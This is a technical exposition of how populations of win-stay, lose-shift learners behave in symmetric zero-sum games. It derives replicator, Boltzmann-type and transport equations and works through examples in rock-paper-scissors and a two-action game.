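In rock-paper-scissors, a gap between the agents' strategies can also move their midpoint away from the equilibrium. Suppose one agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/3 + a, 1/3 − a, 1/3) and the other with probabilities (1/3 − a, 1/3 + a, 1/3). Their midpoint is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and it would stay there under the replicator equation. But one agent favours rock and the other favours paper, so paper meets rock more often than either meets scissors. Paper wins these extra matches, and both agents move from rock towards paper. The midpoint's probability of rock initially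 falls at a rate of 2a², and its probability of paper rises at the same rate.

The gap between the two agents can eventually close because neither can go above 1. With δ = 0.05, the agent at 0.8 in the two-action game reaches 1 after four decisive matches, and the agent at 0.2 reaches it after another twelve.

### Random fluctuations

How much an agent changes after each match depends partly on chance. Pinasco and colleagues derive their differential equation directly from the expected change, as though each agent changed by exactly that amount. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, writes each step of this kind of learning process as an average change plus noise with mean zero, and the differential equation keeps only the average change.

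This is reasonable when the steps are small. During one unit of learning time an agent takes 1/δ steps, and their average parts add up to an amount that does not depend on δ. The random parts partly cancel, leaving a remainder of order √δ. For example, suppose everyone in a large population plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. Then no agent's strategy changes on average, but four ninths of an agent's matches move its probability of rock up or down by δ. After a learning time τ, that probability has a standard deviation of about (2/3)√(δτ), as long as none of the agent's three probabilities gets close to 0. For τ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.15 if δ = 0.05 and 0.02 if δ = 0.001.

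A larger population doesn't reduce this noise for an individual agent, because the agent still learns from one match at a time. Kara and Martins prove their large-population theorem for the shares of agents following each action. One agent's revision changes a share by 1/N, so the randomness in the shares disappears as N grows. A Pavlovian agent's own strategy moves in steps of δ regardless of N, and it comes close to the solution of its equation only if δ is small.

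Darling and Norris make the approximation precise. Consider a process that starts on the solution of its differential equation and whose drift matches the equation exactly. They show that the chance of its straying further than ε from the solution before time T is at most

36AT e^(2KT)/ε².

Here A bounds how fast the squared jumps accumulate, and K measures how sharply the drift changes between states. For N Pavlovian agents taken together, A can be 2Nδ, since a decisive match contributes 4δ² and there are N/(2δ) matches per unit of learning time. For a fixed population and T, the bound therefore goes to zero as δ does, provided the solution stays away from the edge.

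The bound justifies the equation as a limit but is of little use at the step sizes that simulations use. For two agents with δ = 0.05, T = 1 and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 700, although no probability can exceed 1. It also grows exponentially with T, so it doesn't guarantee where agents end up. Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mutation-bias learning* that, under a modified Cross rule, the random process also approaches its differential equation over any finite learning time as the step size goes to zero. They note that this alone doesn't determine the long-run behaviour, and that agents using the plain Cross rule quickly leave the path of the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors.

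The processes in Pemantle's survey have stronger long-run guarantees because their steps shrink, typically as 1/n at step n. The steps still add up to infinity, so the process can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, so the noise eventually dies out. A Pavlovian agent with fixed δ responds as strongly to its millionth match as to its first. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) compares deterministic and random trajectories of agents learning rock-paper-scissors and finds that chance affects learning much as it affects finite evolving populations.

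### The edge

The equations assume that every step is a full δ. Under the 2017 rule, this assumption fails when an agent's probability of playing the losing action is less than δ, and the equations can then push a probability below 0 or above 1. Suppose an agent always plays paper and the population's mean strategy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The equations give rates of change of −1/3 for rock, 0 for paper and 1/3 for scissors, which would immediately make the probability of rock negative. But the agent's probability of rock is already 0, so its strategy changes only when it loses to scissors. Its actual expected change per match is 0 for rock, −δ/3 for paper and δ/3 for scissors.

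The same thing happens at the winning end of the two-action game. An agent who always plays action 1 cannot raise that probability further, yet its equation still gives a rate of 1 − p̄₁, which is positive until everyone else always plays action 1 too. Agents who start closest to the best action reach this point first. Smaller steps narrow the zone in which truncation matters, but they do not solve the problem for an agent at the edge whose equation still gives an outward rate. An accurate calculation must stop outward movement at the edge while still letting the agent move back inside.

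The 2020 rule avoids the problem. For that rule, Pinasco and colleagues obtain the same two terms with payoffs in place of signs, multiplied by the factor h(p) that shrinks to zero at the edge:

dp_l/dτ = h(p)[p_l (Ap̄)_l + p̄_l (Ap)_l].

Solutions of this equation never leave the simplex. Pinasco and colleagues criticise an earlier evolutionary model of mixed strategies because strategies absent at the start remain absent, so agents cannot learn the best way to play. But the factor h(p) in their own model restricts individual agents in a similar way, since it multiplies the second term as well as the first.

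## Averaging the agents' equations

In a large population, the average of all the agents' equations is a replicator equation. Pinasco and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1 of their 2017 paper, and it is their main link between win-stay, lose-shift and evolutionary game theory. A single agent's equation is not a replicator equation, because its second term can introduce an action that the agent has never played.

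### From many equations to one

Number the agents from 1 to N, and write p^(i) for the mixed strategy of agent i. In a large population, away from the edge of the simplex, this agent follows

dp_l^(i)/dτ = p_l^(i) (Hp̄)_l + p̄_l (Hp^(i))_l.

The mean strategy changes at the average of these N rates. In the first term, (Hp̄)_l is the same for every agent, so averaging just replaces p_l^(i) with p̄_l. In the second term, p̄_l is the same for every agent. The other factor, (Hp^(i))_l, is a weighted sum of agent i's probabilities, so its average is the same weighted sum of the average probabilities, which is (Hp̄)_l. Both terms become p̄_l (Hp̄)_l, and the result is

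dp̄_l/dτ = 2 p̄_l (Hp̄)_l.

The average payoff p̄ᵀHp̄ is zero because H is antisymmetric, so this is the replicator equation for H at twice the usual speed. Pinasco and colleagues remove the factor of 2 by changing the unit of time.

The two terms differ for individual agents but have the same average, because every player is also somebody's opponent. Suppose half the agents in the two-action game play action 1 with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. As before, an agent at 0.2 gains 0.1 from its own play of action 1 and 0.4 from its opponents'. For an agent at 0.8, these numbers are swapped, so each term averages 0.25.

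Counting matches gives the same equation more directly. Two random members of a large population play actions l and m with probability 2p̄_l p̄_m. If l wins, both players move probability δ from m to l, which raises p̄_l by 2δ/N. One unit of learning time contains N/(2δ) matches, so these matches raise p̄_l at a rate of 2p̄_l p̄_m. Summing over all m, with a minus sign wherever l loses, gives 2p̄_l (Hp̄)_l.

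This also explains the two factors in front. The 2 comes from both players learning. If only the loser moved towards the winning action, the mean would follow the same path at half the speed. The factor p̄_l appears because an action can gain or lose probability only in matches where somebody plays it. The population therefore cannot pick up an action that nobody plays, although a single learner can pick up one that it does not yet play itself.

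### Where antisymmetry matters

An agent that plays m against l gets the result H_ml and moves H_ml steps from l to m, so its probability of playing l changes by −δH_ml. The two terms of the average are therefore p̄_l (Hp̄)_l and −p̄_l (Hᵀp̄)_l. They are equal only because Hᵀ = −H, meaning that whenever one player wins, the other loses.

It is useful to see what happens without this property. Let B_lm be the number of steps of size δ that an agent moves from m to l after playing l against m, with a negative number for a move in the other direction. The same averaging then gives

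dp̄_l/dτ = p̄_l ((B − Bᵀ)p̄)_l.

The matrix B − Bᵀ is antisymmetric for every B, so any rule that moves a fixed amount of probability between the two actions just played gives the replicator equation of some symmetric zero-sum game. For the 2017 rule, B = H and B − Bᵀ = 2H. If only winners or only losers learn, B − Bᵀ = H.

The theorem in the 2017 preprint also includes an average-payoff term, to show the resemblance to the replicator equation. The term appears as −2p̄ᵀHp̄, without the factor p̄_l that the replicator equation requires. This error has no effect here because H is antisymmetric, which makes p̄ᵀHp̄ zero. With a payoff matrix that is not antisymmetric, the printed formula would subtract the full average payoff from every action's rate of change, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

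### A test for a closed equation

The equation for the mean strategy is closed because it depends on the mean p̄ but not on how the agents are spread around it. A thousand agents at 0.5 and a thousand agents split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 have the same mean, so in the two-action game both populations move towards action 1 at a rate of 0.5.

A reader can check any learning rule for this property. Write down the expected change in an agent's strategy p after one match with a random member of the population. The equation for the mean is closed if two things hold:

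- the other agents enter only through their mean strategy p̄;
- the expression is linear in p, so that no term multiplies two of the agent's own probabilities together.

The second condition works because the average of a linear function over all agents is the function's value at the average agent. If the expression is not linear, some populations with the same mean but different spreads change at different rates.

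The probability that an agent plays l while its opponent plays m is p_l q_m, which already contains one of the agent's own probabilities. A rule therefore passes the test if the change that follows a given pair of actions does not depend on the agent's current strategy. The fixed step δ meets this condition, but the factor h(p) in the 2020 model of Pinasco and colleagues varies with the agent's strategy, so their theorem on the mean strategy covers only agents far enough from the edge for h(p) to be constant.

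Under the Cross rule, an agent that plays action 1 and receives payoff r raises p₁, its probability of playing that action, by r(1 − p₁). The expected change in p₁ therefore contains the product p₁(1 − p₁), whose average across agents depends on the distribution of p₁ and not only on its mean. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, find that a population of such agents changes faster when more of them have p₁ close to 0.5, so they track the whole distribution.

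The table applies the test to five rules in the two-action game. Changes are in units of the step size, and g is the payoff advantage of action 1 over action 2.

| Rule | Expected change in p₁ | Closed? | Rate of change of p̄₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Pavlovian rule | p₁(1 − p̄₁) + (1 − p₁)p̄₁ | Yes | 2p̄₁(1 − p̄₁) |
| The same, but only losers learn | (1 − p₁)p̄₁ | Yes | p̄₁(1 − p̄₁) |
| Learning tit-for-tat | p̄₁ − p₁ | Yes | 0 |
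| 2017 rule with forgetting | As for the 2017 rule, plus κ(1/2 − p₁) | Yes | 2p̄₁(1 − p̄₁) + κ(1/2 − p̄₁) |
| Cross rule | g p₁(1 − p₁) | No | g[p̄₁(1 − p̄₁) − variance of p₁] |

A closed equation need not be useful or be a replicator equation. Under learning tit-for-tat, which does not depend on who won, agents become more alike but their mean does not change, so the population does not learn which action is better.

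After every match, the rule with forgetting adds a small drift towards choosing at random. With κ = 0.1, the mean settles at about 0.976 instead of 1. An action that nobody plays also comes back into use, which is impossible under the replicator equation. A closed equation is a replicator equation only if each action's rate of change, divided by its share, equals the action's expected payoff in some game minus the population's average payoff in that game. With forgetting, this quotient grows without limit as the share goes to zero, so no payoff matrix can produce it.

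### How much a finite population changes

The extra term in the finite-population equation, −(2/N) p_l (Hp)_l, is quadratic in the agent's own strategy, so it fails the test and brings the spread of agents back in. In the time unit that Pinasco and colleagues use, the mean strategy follows

dp̄_l/dt = 2p̄_l (Hp̄)_l − (2/N²) Σ_i p_l^(i) (Hp^(i))_l.

The sum has N terms and the factor in front of it contains 1/N², so the correction is of order 1/N. Action l always draws against itself, so |(Hp)_l| is at most 1 − p_l. Each term of the sum therefore lies between −1/4 and 1/4, and the whole correction is at most 1/(2N). With 10,000 agents that is 0.00005, whereas the main term in rock-paper-scissors raises the probability of paper at a rate of 0.18 when the mean strategy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

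If all agents have the same strategy, the sum equals N p̄_l (Hp̄)_l, and the right side becomes 2(1 − 1/N) p̄_l (Hp̄)_l. The population follows the path of the replicator equation, slowed by the factor 1 − 1/N. Even this slowdown depends on the choice of time unit. In learning time, the right side has an additional factor N/(N − 1), which cancels it exactly and leaves

dp̄_l/dτ = 2p̄_l (Hp̄)_l − [2/(N − 1)] C_l,

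where C_l is the covariance of p_l and (Hp)_l across agents, that is, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Differences between agents are thus the only source of the correction.

In the two-action game, C₁ is minus the variance of p₁, so the population learns slightly faster when agents' values of p₁ differ. An agent's opponents are on average slightly less like it than the whole population, which includes the agent itself, so it draws less often. If half the agents have p₁ = 0.2 and half have p₁ = 0.8, the variance is 0.09 and the extra rate is 0.18/(N − 1). This is 0.18 for two agents, the difference between the rates of 0.5 and 0.68 found earlier, and about 0.002 for 100 agents.

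Such a small correction matters only where the main term is close to zero, or over a learning time comparable with N. Chance usually has a larger effect. At the centre of rock-paper-scissors, with 10,000 agents and δ = 0.05, the mean probability of rock has a standard deviation of about 0.002 after one unit of learning time, compared with 0.15 for a single agent. The path of the mean becomes smoother as the population grows, while an individual's path does not.

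### What the signs leave out

Pavlovian learners follow the replicator equation for H, not for their actual payoffs. Their equilibrium can therefore be wrong when payoffs differ in size, as in the version of rock-paper-scissors where paper should have extra weight. Ignoring the size of payoffs can also change whether the population settles down.

Suppose each win in rock-paper-scissors pays b and each loss costs a, with draws worth 0. The equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for any positive a and b. To see how the ordinary replicator equation behaves around it, take the product V = p₁p₂p₃, which is largest at the centre of the simplex and zero on the edge. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three shares:

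(1/V) dV/dt = (Ap)₁ + (Ap)₂ + (Ap)₃ − 3pᵀAp.

The first three terms add up to b − a, because each action wins b from one action and loses a to another. The average payoff pᵀAp is (b − a)(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₁). Substituting these and rearranging gives

(1/V) dV/dt = ½(b − a)[(p₁ − p₂)² + (p₂ − p₃)² + (p₃ − p₁)²].

The square bracket is positive everywhere except at the centre. If b > a, V keeps rising and the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If b < a, V keeps falling and the population spirals out towards the edge. If b = a, V is constant and the population circles for ever. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) obtains the same three cases from a general criterion for games with any number of actions.

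The sign matrix is the same for every positive a and b, so the mean strategy of Pavlovian learners circles in all three cases. With b = 2 and a = 1, the replicator equation for the actual payoffs brings a population that starts near the centre to about 30% of its original distance from the centre after one circuit, while the mean strategy of Pavlovian learners returns to its starting point.

Making the steps proportional to payoffs would not restore the spiral. The winner would move bδ and the loser aδ, both from the losing action to the winning one. In the earlier notation, B = A, so B − Bᵀ = (a + b)H. The factor a + b changes the speed of the cycles but not their shape.

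In *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, Loginov (2019) finds the same closed orbits under another rule that ignores the size of payoffs. Each agent has one fixed action and occasionally copies a random agent whose latest payoff was higher than its own. The two payoffs come from separate matches, so the rule still responds to the order of all the payoffs in the matrix. Loginov compares nine versions of rock-paper-scissors that assign wins of 1, 2 and 3 and losses of 1, 2 and 3 to the actions in different ways. The interior rest point attracts the population in three versions, repels it in three and is surrounded by closed orbits in the other three. All nine have the same sign matrix, so the mean strategy of Pavlovian learners would circle (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in every one.

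The replicator equation for the actual payoffs also gives closed orbits in all nine games, though not always around the same point. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) cites a theorem by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund that a population spirals in if the product of the three wins is larger than the product of the three losses, spirals out if it is smaller, and circles if the two are equal. In a zero-sum version, every loss is another action's win, so the products are always equal. Using only the signs of the payoffs can therefore put the centre of the cycles in the wrong place, but it can't turn a spiral into a cycle.

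Pinasco and colleagues assume zero-sum games in their model, but one of their examples, the game with payoffs a and b, is zero-sum only if a = b. Otherwise, the two players' payoffs in each decisive match sum to b − a. The derivation still works because it uses H, which is antisymmetric whenever each decisive match has one winner and one loser, even if the winner's gain differs from the loser's loss.

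In 2020, Pinasco and colleagues kept the game zero-sum by making the second player's payoff the negative of the first player's. Paper then wins b against rock when the first player chooses paper, but only a when the second player does. If chance decides which agent is the first player, a win is worth (a + b)/2 on average whichever action wins, and the actual payoffs also give closed orbits.

Closed orbits are fragile because nothing pulls a population back to its previous orbit. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes how chance makes finite populations of players with fixed actions drift towards the edge. The mean strategy of simulated Pavlovian learners moves inwards instead.

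### Checking the conditions

The mean strategy follows the replicator equation for H if the following conditions hold.

| Condition | Why the derivation needs it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | The average opponent plays the mean strategy | Agents who mostly meet similar agents draw more often, so the spread matters |
| Many agents | An agent's own share of the mean is negligible, and luck averages out | A correction of order 1/N appears, along with random movement of the mean |
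| Small steps | Expected changes can stand in for random ones | Agents wander across the simplex |
| Strategies away from the edge | Every decisive match moves a full δ | Some agents move less than δ or not at all |
| One winner per decisive match | H is antisymmetric | Both players may succeed or fail, and the rule does not define a move |

The condition about the edge can fail from the start. If half the agents always play action 1 and half always play action 2, the mean is 0.5 and the equation gives a rate of 0.5. But only the agents who play action 2 can still learn, so the true rate is 0.25.

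It can also fail later, because random results can carry agents to the edge even when the mean stays near the centre. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) reaches the edge when any of its probabilities falls by 1/3. If the population's mean is also at the centre, the standard deviation of the agent's random movement, (2/3)√(δτ), reaches 1/3 when τ = 1/(4δ). With δ = 0.05 this takes 5 units of learning time, or about 100 matches per agent. With δ = 0.001 it takes 250 units, or about 250,000 matches.

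## Describing an infinite population by its distribution of strategies

The mean strategy follows the replicator equation only while the agents stay away from the edge of the simplex, and the mean alone does not show whether they do. Tracking each agent with its own equation would show this, but an infinite population would need infinitely many equations.

In their 2020 paper, Pinasco and colleagues therefore track the distribution of strategies over the simplex instead of individual agents. All agents use the same rule, so it doesn't matter which agent has which strategy. The distribution gives the fraction of agents whose mixed strategies lie in any region of the simplex. If all agents toss a fair coin between two actions, it is a point mass at (1/2, 1/2). If half always play action 1 and half always play action 2, it consists of two point masses, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pinasco and colleagues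 picture the agents as carried through the simplex by a fluid.

### An equation for random encounters

The equation for this distribution comes from the physics of gases. Ludwig Boltzmann described a thin gas by the distribution of its molecules' velocities, which changes as pairs of molecules collide. In the game, agents correspond to molecules, their mixed strategies to velocities, and matches to collisions. *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* (Helbing, 1998) had already derived evolutionary game equations for agents who imitate one another from Boltzmann-like equations.

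A point mass has no density, so Pinasco and colleagues describe the distribution u_t at time t through averages. Take any continuous function φ on the simplex and average it over the population. The function φ(p) = p_l gives the mean strategy's l-th entry, and φ(p) = p_l² then gives the variance of p_l. The averages of all such functions together determine the distribution, and they change according to the Boltzmann-type equation

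d/dt ∫ φ(p) du_t(p) = ∫∫ E[φ(p*) − φ(p)] du_t(p) du_t(q).

On the right side of the equation, an agent with strategy p meets an opponent with strategy q and changes its strategy to p*. E is the average over the actions the two might draw, and the double integral averages over all possible pairs. Each agent plays one match per unit of time on average. The equation has exactly one solution for every starting distribution (Theorem 4.1).

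The product du_t(p) du_t(q) treats the strategies of two opponents as independent. This is reasonable in an infinite population, where two given agents practically never meet twice. In a small population, opponents may have met before, and their strategies are then not independent because both made the same moves after that match. Pinasco and colleagues start from an infinite population, so they don't prove that a large finite one behaves like it. Two recent papers also leave the step from finite to infinite populations unproved. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) begins with the joint distribution of all players and then assumes independence to reduce it to the distribution of one. *Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies* (Albi, Piu and Reynolds, 2026) models agents who learn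 whether to compromise with others or stick to their own convictions.

### From jumps to a flow

The Boltzmann-type equation is hard to analyse because agents jump from p to p*. When the step size δ is small, the jumps are short, and a Taylor expansion gives

φ(p*) − φ(p) ≈ Σ_l (∂φ/∂p_l)(p_l* − p_l) + ½ Σ_lm (∂²φ/∂p_l∂p_m)(p_l* − p_l)(p_m* − p_m).

The expected value of p_l* − p_l is δh(p)[p_l (Aq)_l + q_l (Ap)_l], with one term for when the agent plays action l and one for when its opponent does. Averaging over opponents replaces q with the mean strategy p̄. The second sum contains products of two steps, so it is of order δ².

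In a single match, both sums vanish as δ goes to zero. Pinasco and colleagues therefore rescale time to τ = δt, or learning time. One unit of τ contains 1/δ matches per agent, so the first sum adds up to an amount that doesn't depend on δ, while the second, which represents the agents' random wandering, adds up to something of order δ and still vanishes. Physicists call this a grazing limit, after collisions so glancing that they barely deflect the particles.

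What remains is a transport equation for the limiting distribution v:

∂v/∂τ + div(F[v]v) = 0, with F_l[v](p) = h(p)[p_l (Ap̄)_l + p̄_l (Ap)_l].

F, the velocity of an agent at p, is the right side of the 2020 rule's equation for a single agent. The product F[v]v is the flow of agents through p, and its divergence, div, measures how much more flows out of a small neighbourhood than flows in. In this equation, no agents appear or vanish, so the number in a region falls by the net outflow. The rest of the population affects an agent's velocity only through p̄.

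In the two-action game, write x for an agent's probability of playing action 1 and x̄ for the population mean of x. The velocity is then h(x)[x(1 − x̄) + (1 − x)x̄]. Suppose c = 0.1 and the agents are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. At first, every agent has h(x) = 0.1 and moves at 0.05, so the distribution shifts towards action 1 without changing shape. Once the mean reaches 0.6, an agent at 0.5 still moves at 0.05, but one at 0.7 moves at only 0.046. Agents with lower x therefore catch up and the distribution narrows, which the equation for the mean cannot show.

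If the initial distribution consists of N point masses, the solution consists of N moving point masses, and the transport equation turns back into one set of equations per agent. Theorem 4.3 states that the transport equation has exactly one solution for each starting distribution, and that two populations that start close together stay close over any finite time. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that agents would have to move to turn one into the other. So if the starting strategies of N agents approximate a smooth distribution well, the solution of their equations also approximates how that distribution evolves. The theorem applies to the deterministic equations, not to the random matches between N agents.

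The factor h(p) matters for these proofs because it makes the velocity fall smoothly to zero at the edge. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* obtains a similar transport equation for players whose probabilities stop at fixed limits. Players can then accumulate at those limits, and the paper leaves open whether its equation always has a unique solution. The truncated steps of the 2017 rule would raise the same difficulty.

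### Adding noise

Pinasco and colleagues also add a random disturbance, r(z − 1/K)G(p), to each agent's strategy after a match. Here r sets the size of the disturbance, and z is a point drawn uniformly at random from the simplex. Subtracting 1/K from each entry of z makes the average disturbance zero. The factor G(p), for which h(p) is one possible choice, never exceeds the agent's smallest probability, which keeps the agent inside the simplex.

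The effect of the noise depends on r²/δ. After n matches, learning has moved an agent by an amount of order δn, while the noise partly cancels and has moved it by only about r√n. At n = 1/δ, learning has had an effect of order 1 and the noise an effect of order r/√δ, whose square is r²/δ. Theorem 4.2 distinguishes three cases as δ and r go to zero.

| Size of the noise | Example | r if δ = 0.0001 | What remains in the limit |
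|---|---|---|---|
| r²/δ → 0 | r = δ | 0.0001 | Drift only: the transport equation |
| r²/δ → λ > 0 | r = √δ | 0.01 | Drift and diffusion |
| r²/δ^α → λ > 0, with 0 < α < 1 | r = δ^(1/4), α = 1/2 | 0.1 | Diffusion only |

With δ = 0.0001, the noise can therefore be a hundred times as large as the learning step before the two have comparable effects. In that case, the limiting equation is

∂v/∂τ + div(F[v]v) = (λ/2) Σ_lm Q_lm ∂²(G²v)/∂p_l∂p_m,

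where Q is the covariance matrix of z. The new term spreads agents out, as diffusion spreads ink in water, so a point mass inside the simplex immediately becomes a cloud. With two actions it is (λ/24) ∂²(G²v)/∂x². The introduction to the 2020 paper prints λ and G in place of λ/2 and G², but the derivation gives the version above.

When noise dominates, it moves the agents across the simplex long before learning has much effect. With α = 1/2 and δ = 0.0001, the noise takes effect within about 100 matches, in which learning can move an agent by at most 0.01. Pinasco and colleagues measure time as δ^α t in this case. The payoff matrix then drops out of the limiting equation, so on that time scale the population behaves the same way whatever game it plays.

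Even without added noise, agents draw their actions at random, but this randomness disappears in the limit because it contributes only terms of order δ. Bou Dagher and colleagues keep such terms in a model where players repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, and the payoff from entering falls as more of the others enter. As the steps shrink, the rounds become frequent enough that the sum of the squared steps does not vanish, so the players' own random choices produce diffusion. The average number of entrants soon comes close to the market's capacity. Over a longer time, the players separate into those who almost always enter and those who almost never do. A limit that drops the squared steps may therefore miss slow effects, and Theorem 4.2 guarantees convergence only over finite intervals of τ.

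### Populations at equilibrium

Suppose that all agents have the same mixed strategy q, and that q gives every action a positive probability. By Theorem 5.1 of the 2020 paper, the following statements are equivalent in a symmetric zero-sum game:

- q is a Nash equilibrium;
- Aq = 0, meaning that every action earns exactly 0 on average against q;
- q is a rest point of the replicator equation;
- under the transport equation, a population with all its agents at q stays there.

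The proof is short. If everyone is at q, then p̄ = q, and the two terms of the velocity are equal:

F_l = 2h(q) q_l (Aq)_l.

Both h(q) and q_l are positive, so the population is at rest exactly when (Aq)_l = 0 for every l. The replicator equation, dq_l/dt = q_l (Aq)_l, has the same interior rest points, and as in any symmetric game, these are exactly the interior Nash equilibria.

Because the 2020 rule uses the payoffs themselves and not just their signs, the agents can stay at the equilibrium of the game they actually play, even if some wins are worth more than others.

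The theorem, which Pinasco and colleagues present as a generalisation of the folk theorem, covers only rest points and does not establish whether a population that starts near q will approach q. It would also fail without the restriction to interior strategies. Always playing action 1 is the Nash equilibrium of the two-action game, yet action 2 earns −1 against it, so Aq is not zero. Conversely, a population in which everyone always plays rock is at rest because h(p) = 0 at the edge, although rock is not an equilibrium.

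A population at q is also at rest only in the limit of small steps, because with a positive δ the random results of matches start to spread the agents out.

### When the mean follows the replicator equation

Theorem 5.2 is the infinite-population version of the result for the mean strategy. As long as every agent stays where h(p) = c, the mean strategy satisfies

dp̄_l/dτ = 2c p̄_l (Ap̄)_l,

which is the replicator equation for the actual payoffs, at 2c times its usual speed. To prove it, average the velocity over the population:

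dp̄_l/dτ = (Ap̄)_l ∫ h(p) p_l dv + p̄_l ∫ h(p) (Ap)_l dv.

If h(p) = c for every agent, c factors out of both integrals, so the two terms are equal, as they were for the 2017 rule.

This argument doesn't require small steps. Setting φ(p) = p_l in the Boltzmann-type equation gives the same result for any δ, because the second derivatives of φ are zero. Mean-zero noise doesn't change the result either. Larger steps and more noise still matter because they move some agents out of the region where h(p) = c sooner. With diffusion, some agents leave it immediately.

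Pinasco and colleagues keep h(p) equal to c by requiring each of an agent's K probabilities to be at least c^(1/K), which makes their product at least c. In rock-paper-scissors with c = 0.01, every agent would have to play every action with a probability of at least 0.215. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an agent at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) also has h(p) = c. Lowering c to 0.001 reduces the minimum probability to 0.1 but makes learning ten times slower. With δ = 0.05, the mean strategy would then take 10,000 matches per agent, instead of 1,000, to change as much as it does in one unit of time under the replicator equation.

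Once some agents are nearer the edge, h(p) varies from agent to agent and can no longer be factored out of the integrals. The integrals become weighted averages in which agents near the edge count for less, so they depend on where each agent is. Keeping the mean near the centre does not prevent this. Suppose half the agents in rock-paper-scissors are at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and half at (0, 1/2, 1/2), again with c = 0.01. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the replicator equation is at rest.

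The half of the agents who favour rock often lose to paper and often beat scissors, so on balance they move from scissors towards paper. The other half would move the opposite way at the same speed if their steps were equally large, but they cannot move because h(p) = 0 for them. The mean therefore leaves the equilibrium, shifting from scissors to paper at a rate of c/12.

In the two-action game, the condition always fails eventually because learning moves the agents to the edge. With c = 0.1, an agent leaves the region where h(x) = c when its probability of playing action 1 exceeds about 0.887.

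Even away from the edge, it is unusual for the mean to follow a closed equation. The agents of Albi and colleagues each follow a replicator equation of their own, comparing the payoff of each action with the average payoff of their own mixed strategy. The derivation has the same steps as for Pavlovian agents, but the equation for the mean contains the covariances between the agents' probabilities. In a game with two actions and constant payoffs, the mean changes at a rate of

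g[x̄(1 − x̄) − variance of x],

where g is the payoff advantage of action 1. This is the same form as under the Cross rule. The distribution is nevertheless easy to follow, because at any time every agent's odds x/(1 − x) have grown by the same factor since the start. That factor and the initial distribution determine where all the agents are, even though the mean alone does not determine its own future.

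### Strategies that reproduce

Boccabella, Natalini and Pareschi (2010), in *On a continuous mixed strategies model for evolutionary game theory*, also describe a population by a distribution over the simplex, but their agents do not learn. Each mixed strategy reproduces according to its payoff, as if it were a separate type. The density f(p) of agents with strategy p changes as

∂f(p)/∂t = f(p)[pᵀAp̄ − p̄ᵀAp̄].

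This is the replicator equation with a continuum of types, so a strategy absent at the start never appears. In one simulation of the prisoner's dilemma by Boccabella and colleagues, every agent initially cooperates with probability at least 1/4, and the population gathers at exactly 1/4 although cooperating less would give a higher payoff. Under a transport equation, agents move through the simplex and can reach strategies that nobody used before. Boccabella and colleagues suggest adding random mutation, as a diffusion term, so that new strategies can appear in their model too.

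Selection also requires differences between agents. With two actions, the mean of x in this model changes at a rate of g times its variance. Any population whose members all have the same strategy is therefore at rest, whether or not that strategy is an equilibrium. By Theorem 5.1, Pavlovian agents who share an interior strategy are at rest only if it is an equilibrium.

The table gives the rate of change of x̄ in the two-action game for three populations, each with a mean of 0.5, using c = 0.1 for the Pavlovian agents. The models use different units of time, so only rates in the same column are comparable.

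| Population | Strategies reproduce (Boccabella and colleagues) | Each agent follows its own replicator equation (Albi and colleagues) | Pavlovian agents, 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent always plays a single action, the variance equals x̄(1 − x̄), and the model with reproduction reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. Under the 2020 Pavlovian rule, the mean strategy instead follows the replicator equation when all agents mix their actions, and it stops changing when none do.

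## Testing the equations on two games

The equation for the mean strategy predicts that the population will settle on action 1 in the two-action game and circle the equilibrium forever in rock-paper-scissors. Pinasco and colleagues simulated both games. Their agents learned action 1 as predicted, but in rock-paper-scissors the mean strategy settled at the equilibrium instead of circling it.

### How fast a population learns the better action

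Write p̄ for the population's average probability of playing action 1. In the two-action game it follows

dp̄/dτ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

The easiest way to solve this is through the odds, p̄/(1 − p̄). The logarithm of the odds changes at the rate dp̄/dτ divided by p̄(1 − p̄), which is always 2. The odds therefore grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in each unit of learning time. Going from p̄ = 0.1 to p̄ = 0.9 raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes

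τ = ½ ln 81 ≈ 2.2.

With δ = 0.01 that is about 220 matches per agent, or 1.1 million matches in a population of 10,000.

This solution holds only until an agent reaches the edge, so it matters how far the agents spread out before then. Subtracting the mean's equation from an agent's shows that the gap between the two changes at a rate of (1 − 2p̄) times the gap. The gap stays proportional to √(p̄(1 − p̄)), so it widens until the mean reaches 1/2 and then narrows. Suppose the agents start evenly spread between 0 and 0.2.

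| Learning time | Mean | Agent that started at 0 | Agent that started at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

Ignoring chance, the first agents reach 1 just as the mean reaches 0.9, so the figure of 220 matches still holds. After that, the mean rises more slowly than the equation predicts, because agents at 1 can't go any higher. This slowdown starts earlier in a population that is more spread out at the start.

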